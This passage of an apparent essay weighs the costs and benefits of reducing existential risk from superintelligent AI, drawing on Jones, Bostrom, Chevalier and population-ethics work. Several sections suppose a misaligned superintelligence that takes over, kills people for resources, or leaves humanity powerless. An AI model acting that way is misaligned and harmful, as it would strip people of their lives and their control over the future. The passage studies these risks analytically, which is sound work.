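The figure of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement. Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and they claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, which may be true for the whole package, but AI accounts for at most 10 billion of the 400 billion dollars. About 300 billion goes to biological risks, and they can defend that part without forecasting unprecedented events. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated 16 trillion dollars, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth 32 billion dollars a year, more than the pandemic measures cost each year.

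The AI part has no such support, so it needs a separate test. If lowering the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth 646 billion dollars, 10 billion dollars of AI work must lower it by about 1.5 in 100,000 over the decade to break even. The programme in the running example achieves two thirds of that reduction with a tenth of the money. It would pass the test comfortably counting only American lives, if its Δp is right and the catastrophe it prevents would come within the decade.

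### Jones's model

The economist Charles Jones tries to find the best amount to spend on AI risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the pandemic. Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in reduced economic activity to limit a disease that killed around 0.3% of those at risk, and many experts think AI is at least as dangerous. Jones then models a typical person who can give up some consumption now to lower a one-off risk of extinction, and who places no value on future generations. Spending is at its best level when one more dollar would cost this person as much welfare as it gains. That gives the condition:

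s / (1 − s) = elasticity × risk × value of life

Here s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk. The elasticity is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, so 10 million dollars divided by 56,000 dollars a year gives about 180. With figures that Jones considers low, the right-hand side is:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

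So it could be worth spending about 1.8% of GDP.

The full model replaces the guessed elasticity with a curve relating spending to risk. The baseline risk is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would lower the risk only from 1% to 0.75%. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP in each of the ten years before the danger arrives, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. If the baseline risk is 0.5%, the best share is 8.3%.

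Since nobody knows the inputs, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, such as 0 to 2% for the risk. On average, the best share of GDP to spend was 8.1%, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. With the other baseline values unchanged, the best share falls to zero if spending is a fifth as effective or if the risk is 0.1%.

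However, the baseline result fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about 135,000 dollars per American. It lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which at 10 million dollars per life is worth about 33,000 dollars. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model measures spending as a share of income over the whole ten years, but the value of life in single years of consumption, so it values a life ten times too highly.

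Correcting this has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. At the 1% risk that Jones presents as conservative, the best spending falls to zero, and with the other baseline values it stays at zero until the risk reaches about 2.4%. At 5%, the median in the survey by Grace and colleagues, the best spending is 8.3% of GDP. Most of the 10 million runs would also give zero. The rough calculation needs a similar adjustment. If 1.8% is a share of one year's income, spreading it over a decade gives 0.18% a year, or about 56 billion dollars for the United States.

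That would still be a great deal of money for AI safety. "The right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now", Jones says in an interview with Stanford's business school. Gilson (2026) puts 1% of American GDP at more than 310 billion dollars a year. Jones's slides from August 2025 end with the more modest claim that 100 billion dollars a year is easy to justify. Over ten years this is about 2,900 dollars per American, so at 10 million dollars per life, the spending must lower the risk by 0.03 percentage points to be worth it. On the baseline curve, it would lower the risk by only about 0.01 points. But the curve treats the tenth trillion dollars as nearly as useful as the first, and in a small field the first billions probably lower the risk much more than the curve implies.

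If spending a year of American GDP, about 31 trillion dollars, removes a quarter of a percentage point of risk, then each billion removes 8 in 100 million on average. The Δp of 1 in 100,000 assumed in the running example is more than a hundred times as large. Both figures are guesses, and the gap between them affects the result more than any dispute about the value of a life.

In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner calculate that a benevolent planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk from AI, even if the risk is as low as the sceptic Yann LeCun believes. They avoid the question of effectiveness by assuming that this sacrifice would eliminate the risk, which no known programme can guarantee. The planner also gives up consumption forever, so this isn't strictly a calculation about people alive today.

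### Objections to using the VSL for extinction

Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York discussed Jones's paper at a conference and called it "admirably bold". In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari finds the comparison with Covid weak, because the pandemic caused identifiable deaths and the cost of limiting them was fairly clear. Climate change may be a better comparison. It has more predictable trends, and the United States spends around 0.6 to 1.2% of GDP on it. Lashkari also doubts the survey evidence on AI risk, and quotes critics who say its questions reflect the concerns of people already worried about extinction.

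A more basic problem is that Jones treats safety spending and the pace of AI development as separate choices. As Lashkari points out, most proposals for reducing the risk also affect development. In *I think we will be ok*, the economist Joshua Gans argues that the only known way to reduce the risk is to slow AI development drastically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. If Gans is right, C consists mainly of the benefits people lose while they wait, and is far larger than any research budget. His claim seems too strong, since it leaves no role for the technical work that the billion dollars would fund.

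Lashkari also questions whether human extinction is just the sum of everyone's deaths. The VSL records what people will pay to protect themselves. They may also care whether their children and their culture survive, in which case the sum is too low. Judith Chevalier, another economist, looked for evidence in what governments actually pay. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, estimates that the United States spent at most 3 billion dollars on asteroid defence and thereby lowered the risk of losing its population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. With 340 million Americans, that implies:

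$3 billion ÷ (0.000012 × 340 million) ≈ $0.75 million per life

This is a tenth of the 7.5 million dollars that Chevalier takes as Jones's benchmark. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the estimate treats an asteroid big enough to destroy a city as if it would kill everyone in the country. Excluding those smaller asteroids raises the estimate to about 1.2 million dollars.

Chevalier offers several explanations. People may think that extinction is less bad than the sum of the deaths, or they may have trouble understanding small probabilities. Countries also have a reason to let others pay, since asteroid defence protects everyone. The last two explain why governments spend too little, but they don't show that the lives are worth less. The billion-dollar programme passes even by this standard, because it saves 3,400 American lives in expectation, at about 294,000 dollars each,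 not counting the other 96% of humanity.

### The billion-dollar programme

For the world as a whole, the calculation is short:

0.00001 × 8.2 billion people = 82,000 lives

$1 billion ÷ 82,000 lives ≈ $12,200 per life

The American VSL is more than a thousand times higher than this. Estimates for low-income countries are much lower, around 100,000 dollars, but the programme's benefits would still exceed its costs at that value. At 1 million dollars per life, the benefits are 82 times the costs, and the programme would break even with a Δp of 1.2 in 10 million. So the weakest of the three claims about ASI risk doesn't depend on counting future generations.

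Bednets are a much harder standard. At 4,000 dollars per life, they save 250,000 people for the same money, about three times as many. To match them, the programme needs:

Δp = 250,000 ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 3 in 100,000

At 5,500 dollars per life, GiveWell's recent average for nets, a little over 2 in 100,000 would be enough. The programme therefore fails the comparison, but only by a factor of two or three, and Δp is uncertain by far more than that. These are the results for some of the values that came up in estimating it:

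| Δp for 1 billion dollars | Where the value comes from | Lives saved | Cost per life | Compared with nets at 4,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 1,000,000 | Running example, if the field has already spent 3 billion dollars | 16,400 | $61,000 | 15 times dearer |
| 1 in 100,000 | Running example | 82,000 | $12,200 | 3 times dearer |
| 5 in 100,000 | Four illustrative shares and a 5% risk | 410,000 | $2,400 | 1.6 times cheaper |
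| 50 in 100,000 | 5% risk, of which the programme removes a hundredth | 4.1 million | $240 | 16 times cheaper |

Someone who counts only present people could reasonably favour either the programme or nets. But the programme can't be a million times better than nets. Even if 1 billion dollars were certain to save all 8.2 billion people, it would save only about 33,000 times as many as the same money spent on nets.

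Counting years of life instead of lives makes the comparison less favourable to the programme, because nets mostly save small children, while an ASI catastrophe would kill people of all ages. Coefficient Giving (2026), which paid for most of GiveWell's recent grant for nets, notes that most of the deaths GiveWell expects the grant to avert are of children under five. If a child gains 60 years of life and an average person 40, the programme needs a Δp of about 4.5 in 100,000 to save as many years as nets.

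The date of the catastrophe also matters. Greaves and MacAskill's risk figure covers a century, and many people alive today will die of other causes before it ends. If the catastrophe would come when only half of them are still alive, the programme saves 41,000 of them at $24,400 each, and each of those has fewer years left to live. This correction is small for people who expect ASI within a decade.

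Counting only present people also changes which projects look worthwhile. Shulman and Thornley use the example of refuges where a small group could survive and later rebuild civilisation. A refuge might preserve humanity's whole future, but it does almost nothing for the billions of people outside it. Research that prevents a takeover protects everyone, so it looks much better than a refuge when only present people count.

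### Catastrophes that leave people alive

The calculation so far has counted only deaths avoided, but not every existential catastrophe kills people. Lashkari mentions concentrated power, mass unemployment and the loss of meaningful work as disasters that need not end in death, and the VSL does not measure the harm from any of them.

Shulman and Thornley don't account for this difference. They include Ord's 10% for AI in the risk of an event that kills at least 5 billion people, but Ord's figure is the probability of an existential catastrophe. The survey by Grace and colleagues doesn't show how much of the risk is lethal, because its question combines extinction with severe disempowerment.

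Some economists question whether a misaligned ASI would kill people at all. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that Jones and others assume the harm without considering the system's incentives. Gans argues that people won't threaten an ASI that is economically valuable to them, so it would have no need to kill them in self-defence. His argument removes one possible motive, but it doesn't cover an ASI that wants the resources people depend on, and it doesn't rule out people losing control peacefully.

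Suppose that half of ASI catastrophes would kill everyone and the other half would leave everyone alive but powerless. The programme then prevents 41,000 deaths in expectation. If being powerless would reduce the value of each person's remaining life by a fifth, preventing the other half of catastrophes adds the equivalent of 8,200 lives, and the programme costs about 20,300 dollars per life. It still easily passes the cost-benefit test, but it now costs five times as much per life as nets.

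The fifth is invented, and it could be too high. Some people might live longer and more comfortably under an ASI than they do now, and might not miss having a say in how the world is run. Researchers could ask people what they would pay to avoid such a future, as they already do for the risk of death, though few people would clearly understand what they were pricing. Even a good answer would cover only the first few decades of a regime that might last millions of years, because most people who would live under it have not been born.

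## Subtracting the cost of delaying superintelligence

So far the cost of the programme, C, has been a billion dollars and nothing else. That is right for work that doesn't change when ASI arrives, such as research on training methods or plans for an emergency. But some well-known proposals lower the risk by delaying ASI, such as a moratorium, a cap on developers' computing power, or a rule that a new system must pass lengthy tests before release. For these, C also includes whatever good ASI would have done during the delay.

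The benefits lost by delaying ASI could be very large. About 170,000 people die every day. If ASI would have prevented all of these deaths, a delay of about twelve hours would lead to as many deaths as the programme in the running example prevents, which is 82,000 in expectation, counting only people alive today. At 1 million dollars per life, the loss from a year's delay would be 62 trillion dollars, far more than the programme's budget. An action that slows AI therefore needs its own calculation.

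### Life expectancy with and without ASI

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) is the most detailed attempt at this calculation. Bostrom, who originally made the case for reducing existential risk, sets future generations aside in this paper and asks what would be best for people who already exist. He thinks building ASI is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition than like Russian roulette.

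The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that ASI would lead to medicine that keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. At that rate people would live for another 1 ÷ 0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years on average. If launching ASI has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 97%

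More generally, let m0 and m1 be the yearly risk of death without and with ASI, and let q0 and q1 be the quality of life without and with it. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if:

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) ÷ (q1 × m0)

If life with ASI were twice as good, the limit would be 98.6%. If ASI added only 20 years to the average life and left its quality unchanged, the limit would be 33%. So the 97% figure depends on ASI almost eliminating ageing. Even 33%, though, is far above most estimates of the risk.

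This calculation compares launching ASI immediately with never launching it. Few people want it never to exist, so the more practical question is how long to wait. Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who call for a global ban of unlimited duration, seem to favour building it eventually.

### How long to wait

In Bostrom's timing model, safety work removes a constant fraction g of the remaining risk each year. If the risk starts at p0, then after t years it is:

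p(t) = p0 × (1 − g)^t

Meanwhile people keep dying at the rate m0. The expected number of years that someone alive today still has is the time they live before the launch, plus the chance that they live to see it and it goes well, multiplied by 1,400:

E(t) = 40 × (1 − e^(−t/40)) + e^(−t/40) × (1 − p(t)) × 1,400

The best time to launch is when E(t) is highest, which happens when the risk has fallen to:

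(m0 − m1) ÷ (m0 + r), where r = −ln(1 − g)

If the risk is already lower than this, waiting only leads to more deaths. The table shows this threshold and some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The times in brackets apply if people discount future years of life by 3% a year.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is below (no discounting) | Wait if risk starts at 5% | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if risk starts at 50% |
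|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None (none) | None (none) | None (29 years) |
| 10% | 19% | None (none) | 8 months (2.6 years) | 9.4 years (11.3 years) |
| 50% | 3.4% | 6.8 months (7.5 months) | 2.6 years (2.6 years) | 3.9 years (3.9 years) |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months (8 months) | 1.3 years (1.3 years) | 1.7 years (1.7 years) |

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favour an early launch. If progress is slow, a year of waiting reduces the risk only slightly while people go on dying. If it is fast, the risk soon becomes so low that further delay isn't worthwhile. The longest waits are justified when progress is moderate, because each year still reduces the risk enough to be worthwhile but the work takes many years.

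When progress is slow, discounting changes the result a great deal because it reduces the value of a long life after ASI. At 3% a year, 1,400 expected years of life are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, while the 40 years people have anyway are worth about 18. The limit for launching now rather than never then falls from 97% to 44%, so more than half of the original limit comes from giving full weight to years centuries away. If life after ASI would be much better than life now, discounting can have the opposite effect, since people who discount the future want the better life to start sooner.

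Bostrom also models safety progress that speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. In one scenario, the system already exists, and the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year and 5% for the five years after that. If the risk starts at 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years, and the risk at launch is about 10%. Bostrom's slogan for this approach is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before using it widely. The rates are assumptions, and nobody has measured how fast a pause would make such a system safer.

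### The break-even point for a one-year delay

A simpler calculation shows roughly what a delay has to achieve. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, or 0.76% of humanity. Suppose that ASI would have prevented all of these deaths, but that launching it now has a 10% chance of killing everyone. An immediate launch then saves 90% of people in expectation. If everyone waits a year, 99.24% are still alive at the launch, so the delay breaks even when the new risk p′ satisfies:

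0.9924 × (1 − p′) = 0.90, which gives p′ ≈ 9.3%

The delay must therefore cut the risk by about 0.7 percentage points. This is slightly less than the 0.76% who die, because a tenth of them would have died in the catastrophe anyway. If the risk were 50%, a cut of 0.4 points would be enough.

It is unknown whether a year's delay would achieve this. The earlier illustration assumed that each extra month of preparation lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, or 1.2 points a year. On that guess, a month's delay saves 8.2 million people in expectation and loses about 5 million, so it is worthwhile even for people alive today. If a month of preparation lowered the risk by only half as much, the delay would not be worthwhile for them.

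This result is more favourable to delay than Bostrom's tables are. If the risk is 10% and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year, waiting a year removes one percentage point, which is more than enough to break even. Launching at once is still best in his model, because it turns 40 years of remaining life into a constant 2.5% yearly risk of death for everyone. That would mean about 205 million deaths in the first year. The actual number is less than a third of that, because most people are young enough to survive a short delay. With the actual death rate in his formula and 10% yearly progress, the risk above which waiting is better falls from 19% to about 6%, and the best wait when the risk starts at 20% grows from eight months to around ten years. The 97% limit is unaffected, since it depends only on average life expectancy.

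The break-even calculation is crude. It assumes that ASI would prevent every death. If ASI prevented only half of them, the delay would need to cut the risk by only about 0.35 points. The calculation also counts all deaths equally. That makes sense if everyone who survives gets another 1,400 years, but if ASI would add only a decade or two, the mostly elderly people who die during a delay lose less than the young people who would die in a catastrophe. On the other hand, a delay also prolongs poverty and illness, and leaves people exposed to wars and pandemics that ASI might have helped prevent.

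Delaying the launch of ASI by a year would delay its cures by a year, even though new treatments take years to pass clinical trials and reach most of the world. If the cures would arrive ten years after launch, the people who lose their lives to the delay are those who would die in the eleventh year instead of the first. The familiar objection that ASI would not stop people dying on the day it was launched therefore matters less than it seems to.

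### Wealth and longer lives

ASI could also make people much richer, and a delay would postpone that too. Before modelling safety spending, Jones asked how much risk this would justify. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones supposes that advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year, but that each year of using it brings a 1% chance of human extinction. Society chooses how long to run the AI before switching it off. The best choice is to keep going until:

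value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = growth rate ÷ yearly risk = 10% ÷ 1% = 10

In the United States, a year of life is worth about 250,000 dollars and a person consumes about 40,000 dollars a year, so the ratio of the two is about 6 today. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and each extra dollar matters less to them. How quickly it rises depends on the curvature of utility, meaning how fast extra consumption loses value.

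With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The ratio then rises so slowly that society should run the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the standard measure of risk aversion is 2 instead of 1, utility is more curved, and society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk is 4%. Wellbeing then has a ceiling, and even infinite consumption would make the average American only a sixth better off than today.

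The results are just as sensitive to the level of risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, the target ratio is 5. That is below today's 6, so society should never switch the AI on, even with logarithmic utility. Jones says that both risk figures are "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the trade-off works.

For people who are strongly averse to risk, longer lives change the result much more than wealth does. They gain little from extra wealth, such as a third car, but a longer life is the same kind of good that extinction would take away. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's SIEPR, Jones says that halving mortality raises the acceptable risk from 4% to "25 percent or even more". Both Jones and Bostrom get their highest figures from medical gains, so someone who doubts that ASI would greatly extend life has much less reason to hurry,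 however rich it would make people.

Jones's simple model has no growth without AI and no option to make the AI safer first. Houlden (2024), in an extension of *The AI Dilemma*, adds both and finds that ordinary growth of 2% a year weakens the case for accepting the risk. Houlden also tests a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause makes people worse off in most cases. It helps only if utility is not very curved and either people discount the future little or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%. The extension leaves out gains in life expectancy, and its results depend on invented rates of safety progress.

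### Objections to Bostrom's paper

The mathematician Olle Häggström counts Bostrom among his main influences but was appalled by the paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that the paper measures people's wellbeing and mostly ignores their preferences. He expects that, if asked, few ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. Bostrom does not discuss consent, but Häggström thinks that nobody should take such a gamble without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

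A survey could test the first claim, though people might well change their answers after thinking about how they will otherwise die. The point about consent doesn't depend on a survey. A patient chooses whether to have risky surgery, while an ASI developer would choose for everyone, including people who would refuse.

The AI researcher Jan Kulveit objected on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, that people also care about their children and about whether the world ends. Lashkari raised much the same objection to the VSL. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours waiting but concern for elderly parents favours hurrying. He conceded that he had not analysed the wish for humanity to continue, which seems a serious omission.

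Another commenter showed how much even a weak wish of this kind could matter, by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years, and life expectancy falls from 1,120 more years to 1,008. The wait was at least four years for every combination of risk and progress in Bostrom's basic timing table. Launching late harms present people surprisingly little in this model, because each year of delay takes away only a small part of a very long expected life.

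The same critic pointed out that the reasoning behind the 97% limit would equally support killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. The expected life-years are the same, and this version leaves survivors who could continue the species. Bostrom replied that the simple model was meant only to show when life expectancy rises, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat a lottery that kills people differently from allowing technology to progress.

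Other commenters questioned the range of outcomes in the paper, which compares a long life with a quick death. A badly controlled ASI, or one controlled by a few people, might instead keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The new medicine might also reach only the rich. Anti-ageing research might succeed without ASI, and Bostrom agrees that this would make longer waits worthwhile. He includes scenarios with much lower mortality, but doesn't estimate how likely they are.

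Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected to the whole approach and compared it to analysing what someone should do if they want to live and don't care whom they kill. He argued that past generations would have risked humanity's survival on slim hopes of immortality if they had reasoned this way. Some readers defended the paper. One wrote that a pause would do grave harm to billions of living people, and that the community avoids taking this harm seriously.

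In the discussion, Bostrom wrote about the paper's focus on existing people, "I would not argue that this is the correct stance". He sees it as one part of a more complex view, and says that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Häggström thinks Bostrom is making a bold claim and then retreating to a safe one when challenged. Häggström has a point about the presentation, since the paper's conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only if future generations don't count. But the loss that the paper describes is real, and supporters of delay who count future generations still have to subtract it from the benefits of delay.

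### If future generations count

Bostrom's 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*, reached a very different result because it counted everyone who might ever live. On that view, lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If humanity could use the galaxies for at least a billion years, a 10-million-year delay would lose at most 1% of that time, while an extra percentage point of risk would lose 1% of it in expectation.

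For people alive today, by contrast, cutting a 10% risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of only about a year and a half. The reduction of 1 in 100,000 in the running example would justify a delay of about twelve hours if only present people count, and about 10,000 years if all future people count equally.

These figures assume that humanity is safe while it waits. If other dangers bring a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and ASI would have removed them, each year of delay has to lower the risk from ASI by about 0.1 percentage points to offset this. Bostrom thinks a pause could also backfire in several ways, including by becoming permanent. If humanity can achieve most of its potential only with ASI, a 1% chance of never building it would roughly cancel a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk from ASI. For someone who counts future generations, these dangers matter far more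 than the length of the delay.

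## Adding the lives of future generations

If we count everyone who might ever live, the value of the billion-dollar programme depends mostly on how many people that is. *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry, 2021) estimates this by multiplying the number of centuries civilisation could last by the number of lives it could support per century.

### How many lives there could be

Newberry starts with a humanity that never leaves Earth. Related human species lasted about a million years on average, and the United Nations projects a population of about 11 billion by 2100. If roughly that many people live in each century, the future contains:

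10^4 centuries × 10^10 lives per century = 10^14 lives

Greaves and colleagues get the same total another way, from a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for the billion years that Earth stays habitable.

Beyond Earth, the main limit is energy. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much power as Earth receives, so a civilisation that used all of it could support about 10^19 people per century. Digital minds, meaning conscious beings that run on computers, could be far more numerous. If each needs about 20 watts, like a human brain, then 1% of the sunlight that reaches Earth could run around 85 trillion of them. Greaves and MacAskill use six of Newberry's scenarios:

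| Scenario | Duration in centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^14 |
| Earth, digital minds | 10^4 | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^8 | 10^19 | 10^27 |
| Solar System, digital minds | 10^7 | 10^23 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^11 | 10^25 | 10^36 |
| Milky Way, digital minds | 10^11 | 10^34 | 10^45 |

(The fifth row seems to contain a slip. A hundred billion stars with 10^19 lives around each would give 10^30 lives per century.)

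The formula needs an average of these futures, weighted by their probabilities, and the largest one dominates it. Suppose someone is 99% confident that humanity will stay on Earth, and gives the Solar System 0.99% and the Milky Way 0.01%, all without digital minds. The three contributions are:

- Earth: 0.99 × 10^14 ≈ 10^14 lives
- Solar System: 0.0099 × 10^27 ≈ 10^25 lives
- Milky Way: 0.0001 × 10^36 = 10^32 lives

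The total is 10^32, and the scenario this person considers 99% likely adds almost nothing to it. Pessimism affects the average much less than optimism does. Even a 50% chance that there are no future people only halves it, while a credence of 1 in 10^21 in a Milky Way full of digital minds is enough to produce an average of 10^24.

Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is 10^24 future lives. To avoid relying entirely on tiny credences in speculative futures, they also use a low estimate of 10^18, which corresponds to a one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System, and a restricted estimate of 10^14, which excludes both space settlement and digital minds. They think any reasonable estimate is at least 10^24, which seems a little too confident. Newberry describes an extremely sceptical reader who gives settling the Solar System a 1 in 10,000 chance and settling anything larger no chance.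 He reports 10^28 lives for this reader, but multiplying the inputs he lists gives about 10^23.

In *With a Whimper* (2023), the economists Geruso and Spears question even the 10^14. Two thirds of people live in countries where women have too few children to replace their generation. If the whole world settled at the recent American rate of 1.66 children per woman, fewer than 30 billion people would be born after today, compared with about 120 billion so far. Geruso and Spears don't predict that the decline would continue until no one is left, and they cite a forecast with a 10% chance that fertility recovers by 2300. If a recovery led to 10^14 lives, that 10% chance would still make the expected number 10^13. Their projection covers only human births, so it places no limit on the number of digital minds.

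The Doomsday Argument is a more abstract objection. If the future held 10^14 people, those alive today would be among the first 0.2% of everyone who ever lives. That would be a surprising coincidence, so perhaps the future is much smaller. Newberry replies that a larger total population also makes any given person more likely to exist, and that on one standard way of reasoning the two effects cancel exactly. Philosophers still disagree about whether to reason that way. But the argument also implies a probability distribution over population size with a tail so long that its average is infinite, so it is an odd basis for a low expected number of future people.

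### The billion-dollar programme with future lives included

If the catastrophe would destroy the whole value of the future, the programme's Δp of 1 in 100,000 gives these results, leaving out the people already alive:

| Estimate | Future lives | Lives saved in expectation | Cost per life | Compared with nets at 4,000 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fertility stays at 1.66 | 3 × 10^10 | 300,000 | $3,300 | 1.2 times cheaper |
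| Restricted | 10^14 | 10^9 | $1 | 4,000 times cheaper |
| Low | 10^18 | 10^13 | A hundredth of a cent | 40 million times cheaper |
| Main | 10^24 | 10^19 | One ten-billionth of a dollar | 40 trillion times cheaper |

The low and main estimates, but not the restricted one, support the claim that the programme is at least a million times better than the alternatives. The restricted estimate still leaves a lot of room for error in Δp. Greaves and MacAskill work out how pessimistic someone would have to be to prefer nets at 10^14 lives. If the risk from ASI were only 0.001%, and a billion dollars removed only 0.001% of that risk, the programme would cost 100,000 dollars per life. They consider that combination unreasonable, but admit that the issue is contentious.

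### Whether it is a loss if people never exist

All of these results assume that it is bad if happy people never come into existence. Torres (2025) sorts views of extinction into three groups in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*. Equivalence views hold that extinction is bad only to the extent that the way it happens is bad, for instance if everyone dies in terror. Further-loss views also count the loss of everything that would have come later as bad. Pro-extinctionist views hold that it would be better if humanity no longer existed.

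Totalism is a further-loss view. Nearly everyone agrees that if a child would live in constant agony, that suffering is a reason not to create the child. The main argument for totalism is that it seems arbitrary to count misery in this way and ignore happiness. Totalism counts both, whoever has them. It is also easy to apply under uncertainty, because we can maximise expected total wellbeing.

The best-known objection to totalism is that, for any population of people with excellent lives, it ranks some much larger population with lives barely worth living as better. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Totalism can also require large sacrifices from people alive today. The philosopher Teruji Thomas points out in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (2019) that a one-in-a-million chance of 10^16 extra lives could easily outweigh the wellbeing of everyone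 now alive.

Person-affecting views hold that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. By this standard, extinction is terrible for those it kills, but the absence of later generations adds nothing to the loss, because people who never exist are not worse off. These views are attractive because they tie ethics to people who can gain or lose. They would also explain why a couple who decide against having a happy child have wronged nobody.

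The main difficulty for person-affecting views is the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous. Almost any large policy changes who meets whom and when they conceive, so after a few generations different people exist than would have otherwise. Suppose one policy leads to a future population with modest lives, and another leads to different people with much better lives but leaves us slightly worse off. A narrow person-affecting view favours the first policy, because the second is worse for us and would not have made anyone in the modest future better off. Greaves and MacAskill think this makes narrow views implausible. A wide view matches the people in one future with those in the other, compares how well off each pair is, and favours the second policy.

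Many people also hold the asymmetry, the view that we should not create people who would certainly have bad lives but are not required to create people who would certainly have good ones. The usual argument, as Thomas explains, is that someone we create to live in misery can complain about what we did, while a happy person we didn't create does not exist to complain. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* gives another argument, based on theories that treat happiness as just the absence of cravings and frustrations. On these theories, an empty world has no problem that adding a happy life would fix.

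An oversimplified version of the asymmetry implies that extinction would be better than any long future, because any long future will include some miserable people, and their complaints would count while the happiness of everyone else would not. Thomas doesn't find this argument compelling, and borrows a distinction between reasons that require an action and reasons that merely justify it. On this view, good lives may never require us to continue the species, but they can make it permissible despite the bad lives that come with them.

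In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley challenges all person-affecting views with cases in which one person splits into two. He argues that these views either lose their apparent advantages, because splitting recreates the problems they were meant to avoid, or are not very person-affecting. If digital people could copy themselves, such cases would no longer be hypothetical.

### Person-affecting views under uncertainty

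The programme changes only the probability that future people exist, and the asymmetry as stated applies only when outcomes are certain. Thomas fills this gap with some general principles. One of them says that it makes no difference which state of the world brings a person a given pair of results from the two options, as long as the probability of that pair stays the same. Together, the principles imply that once a theory settles every choice without risk, it also settles every choice with risk. Thomas applies this to a view that is wide and also "hard", meaning that the creation of happy people can never justify a cost to people who exist anyway. To compare two options, add up:

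- the difference in total wellbeing for people who exist under both options
- the difference in wellbeing for everyone else, leaving out the extra people in the larger population
- the wellbeing of the extra people, but only if their lives would be bad.

When the outcomes are uncertain, the rule uses expected numbers of people and expected totals of wellbeing.

Suppose the catastrophe would leave nobody alive, and the future would otherwise hold 10^14 good lives. The programme adds a billion future lives in expectation, but on the hard view they count for nothing because all of them are extra. That leaves the 82,000 people alive today whom the programme saves in expectation. Nets save 250,000 for the same money, so the hard view recommends nets. A soft view, on which good new lives can justify some harm to people who exist anyway, would permit either. Thomas favours something like this in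 the published version of *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, which argues that creating good lives can justify doing harm but cannot require it.

### Whether a large population exists either way

Greaves and MacAskill argue that the case for reducing ASI risk largely avoids this problem. They expect a vast population to exist even under a ruling ASI or an entrenched dictator. Safety work would then make future lives better without determining whether there are any, and this improvement matters on wide person-affecting views as well as on totalism.

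Thomas's rule shows how far this takes us. Let N be the number of people in the good future and M the smaller number in the future after the catastrophe. If the risk is small and all the lives are worth living, the value of the programme to future people is roughly:

Δp × M × (average wellbeing in the good future − average wellbeing after the catastrophe)

The wide, hard view counts only as many lives as the worse future would contain. If the good future holds 10^24 people and the catastrophe leaves ten billion, the 10^24 barely affects the result. If life after the catastrophe is half as good, M must be at least 50 billion for the programme to match nets on this view. With ten billion surviving humans per century, M would reach 50 billion in five centuries.

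The argument therefore needs a large population whose wellbeing matters to exist after the catastrophe. Many humans might survive, which is plausible if a dictator wants followers but less so if an ASI wants the resources they live on. Otherwise, the AIs themselves must have moral status, meaning that their wellbeing matters for its own sake. If humans die out and their successors feel nothing, the catastrophe counts as extinction in population ethics, even if machines fill the galaxy.

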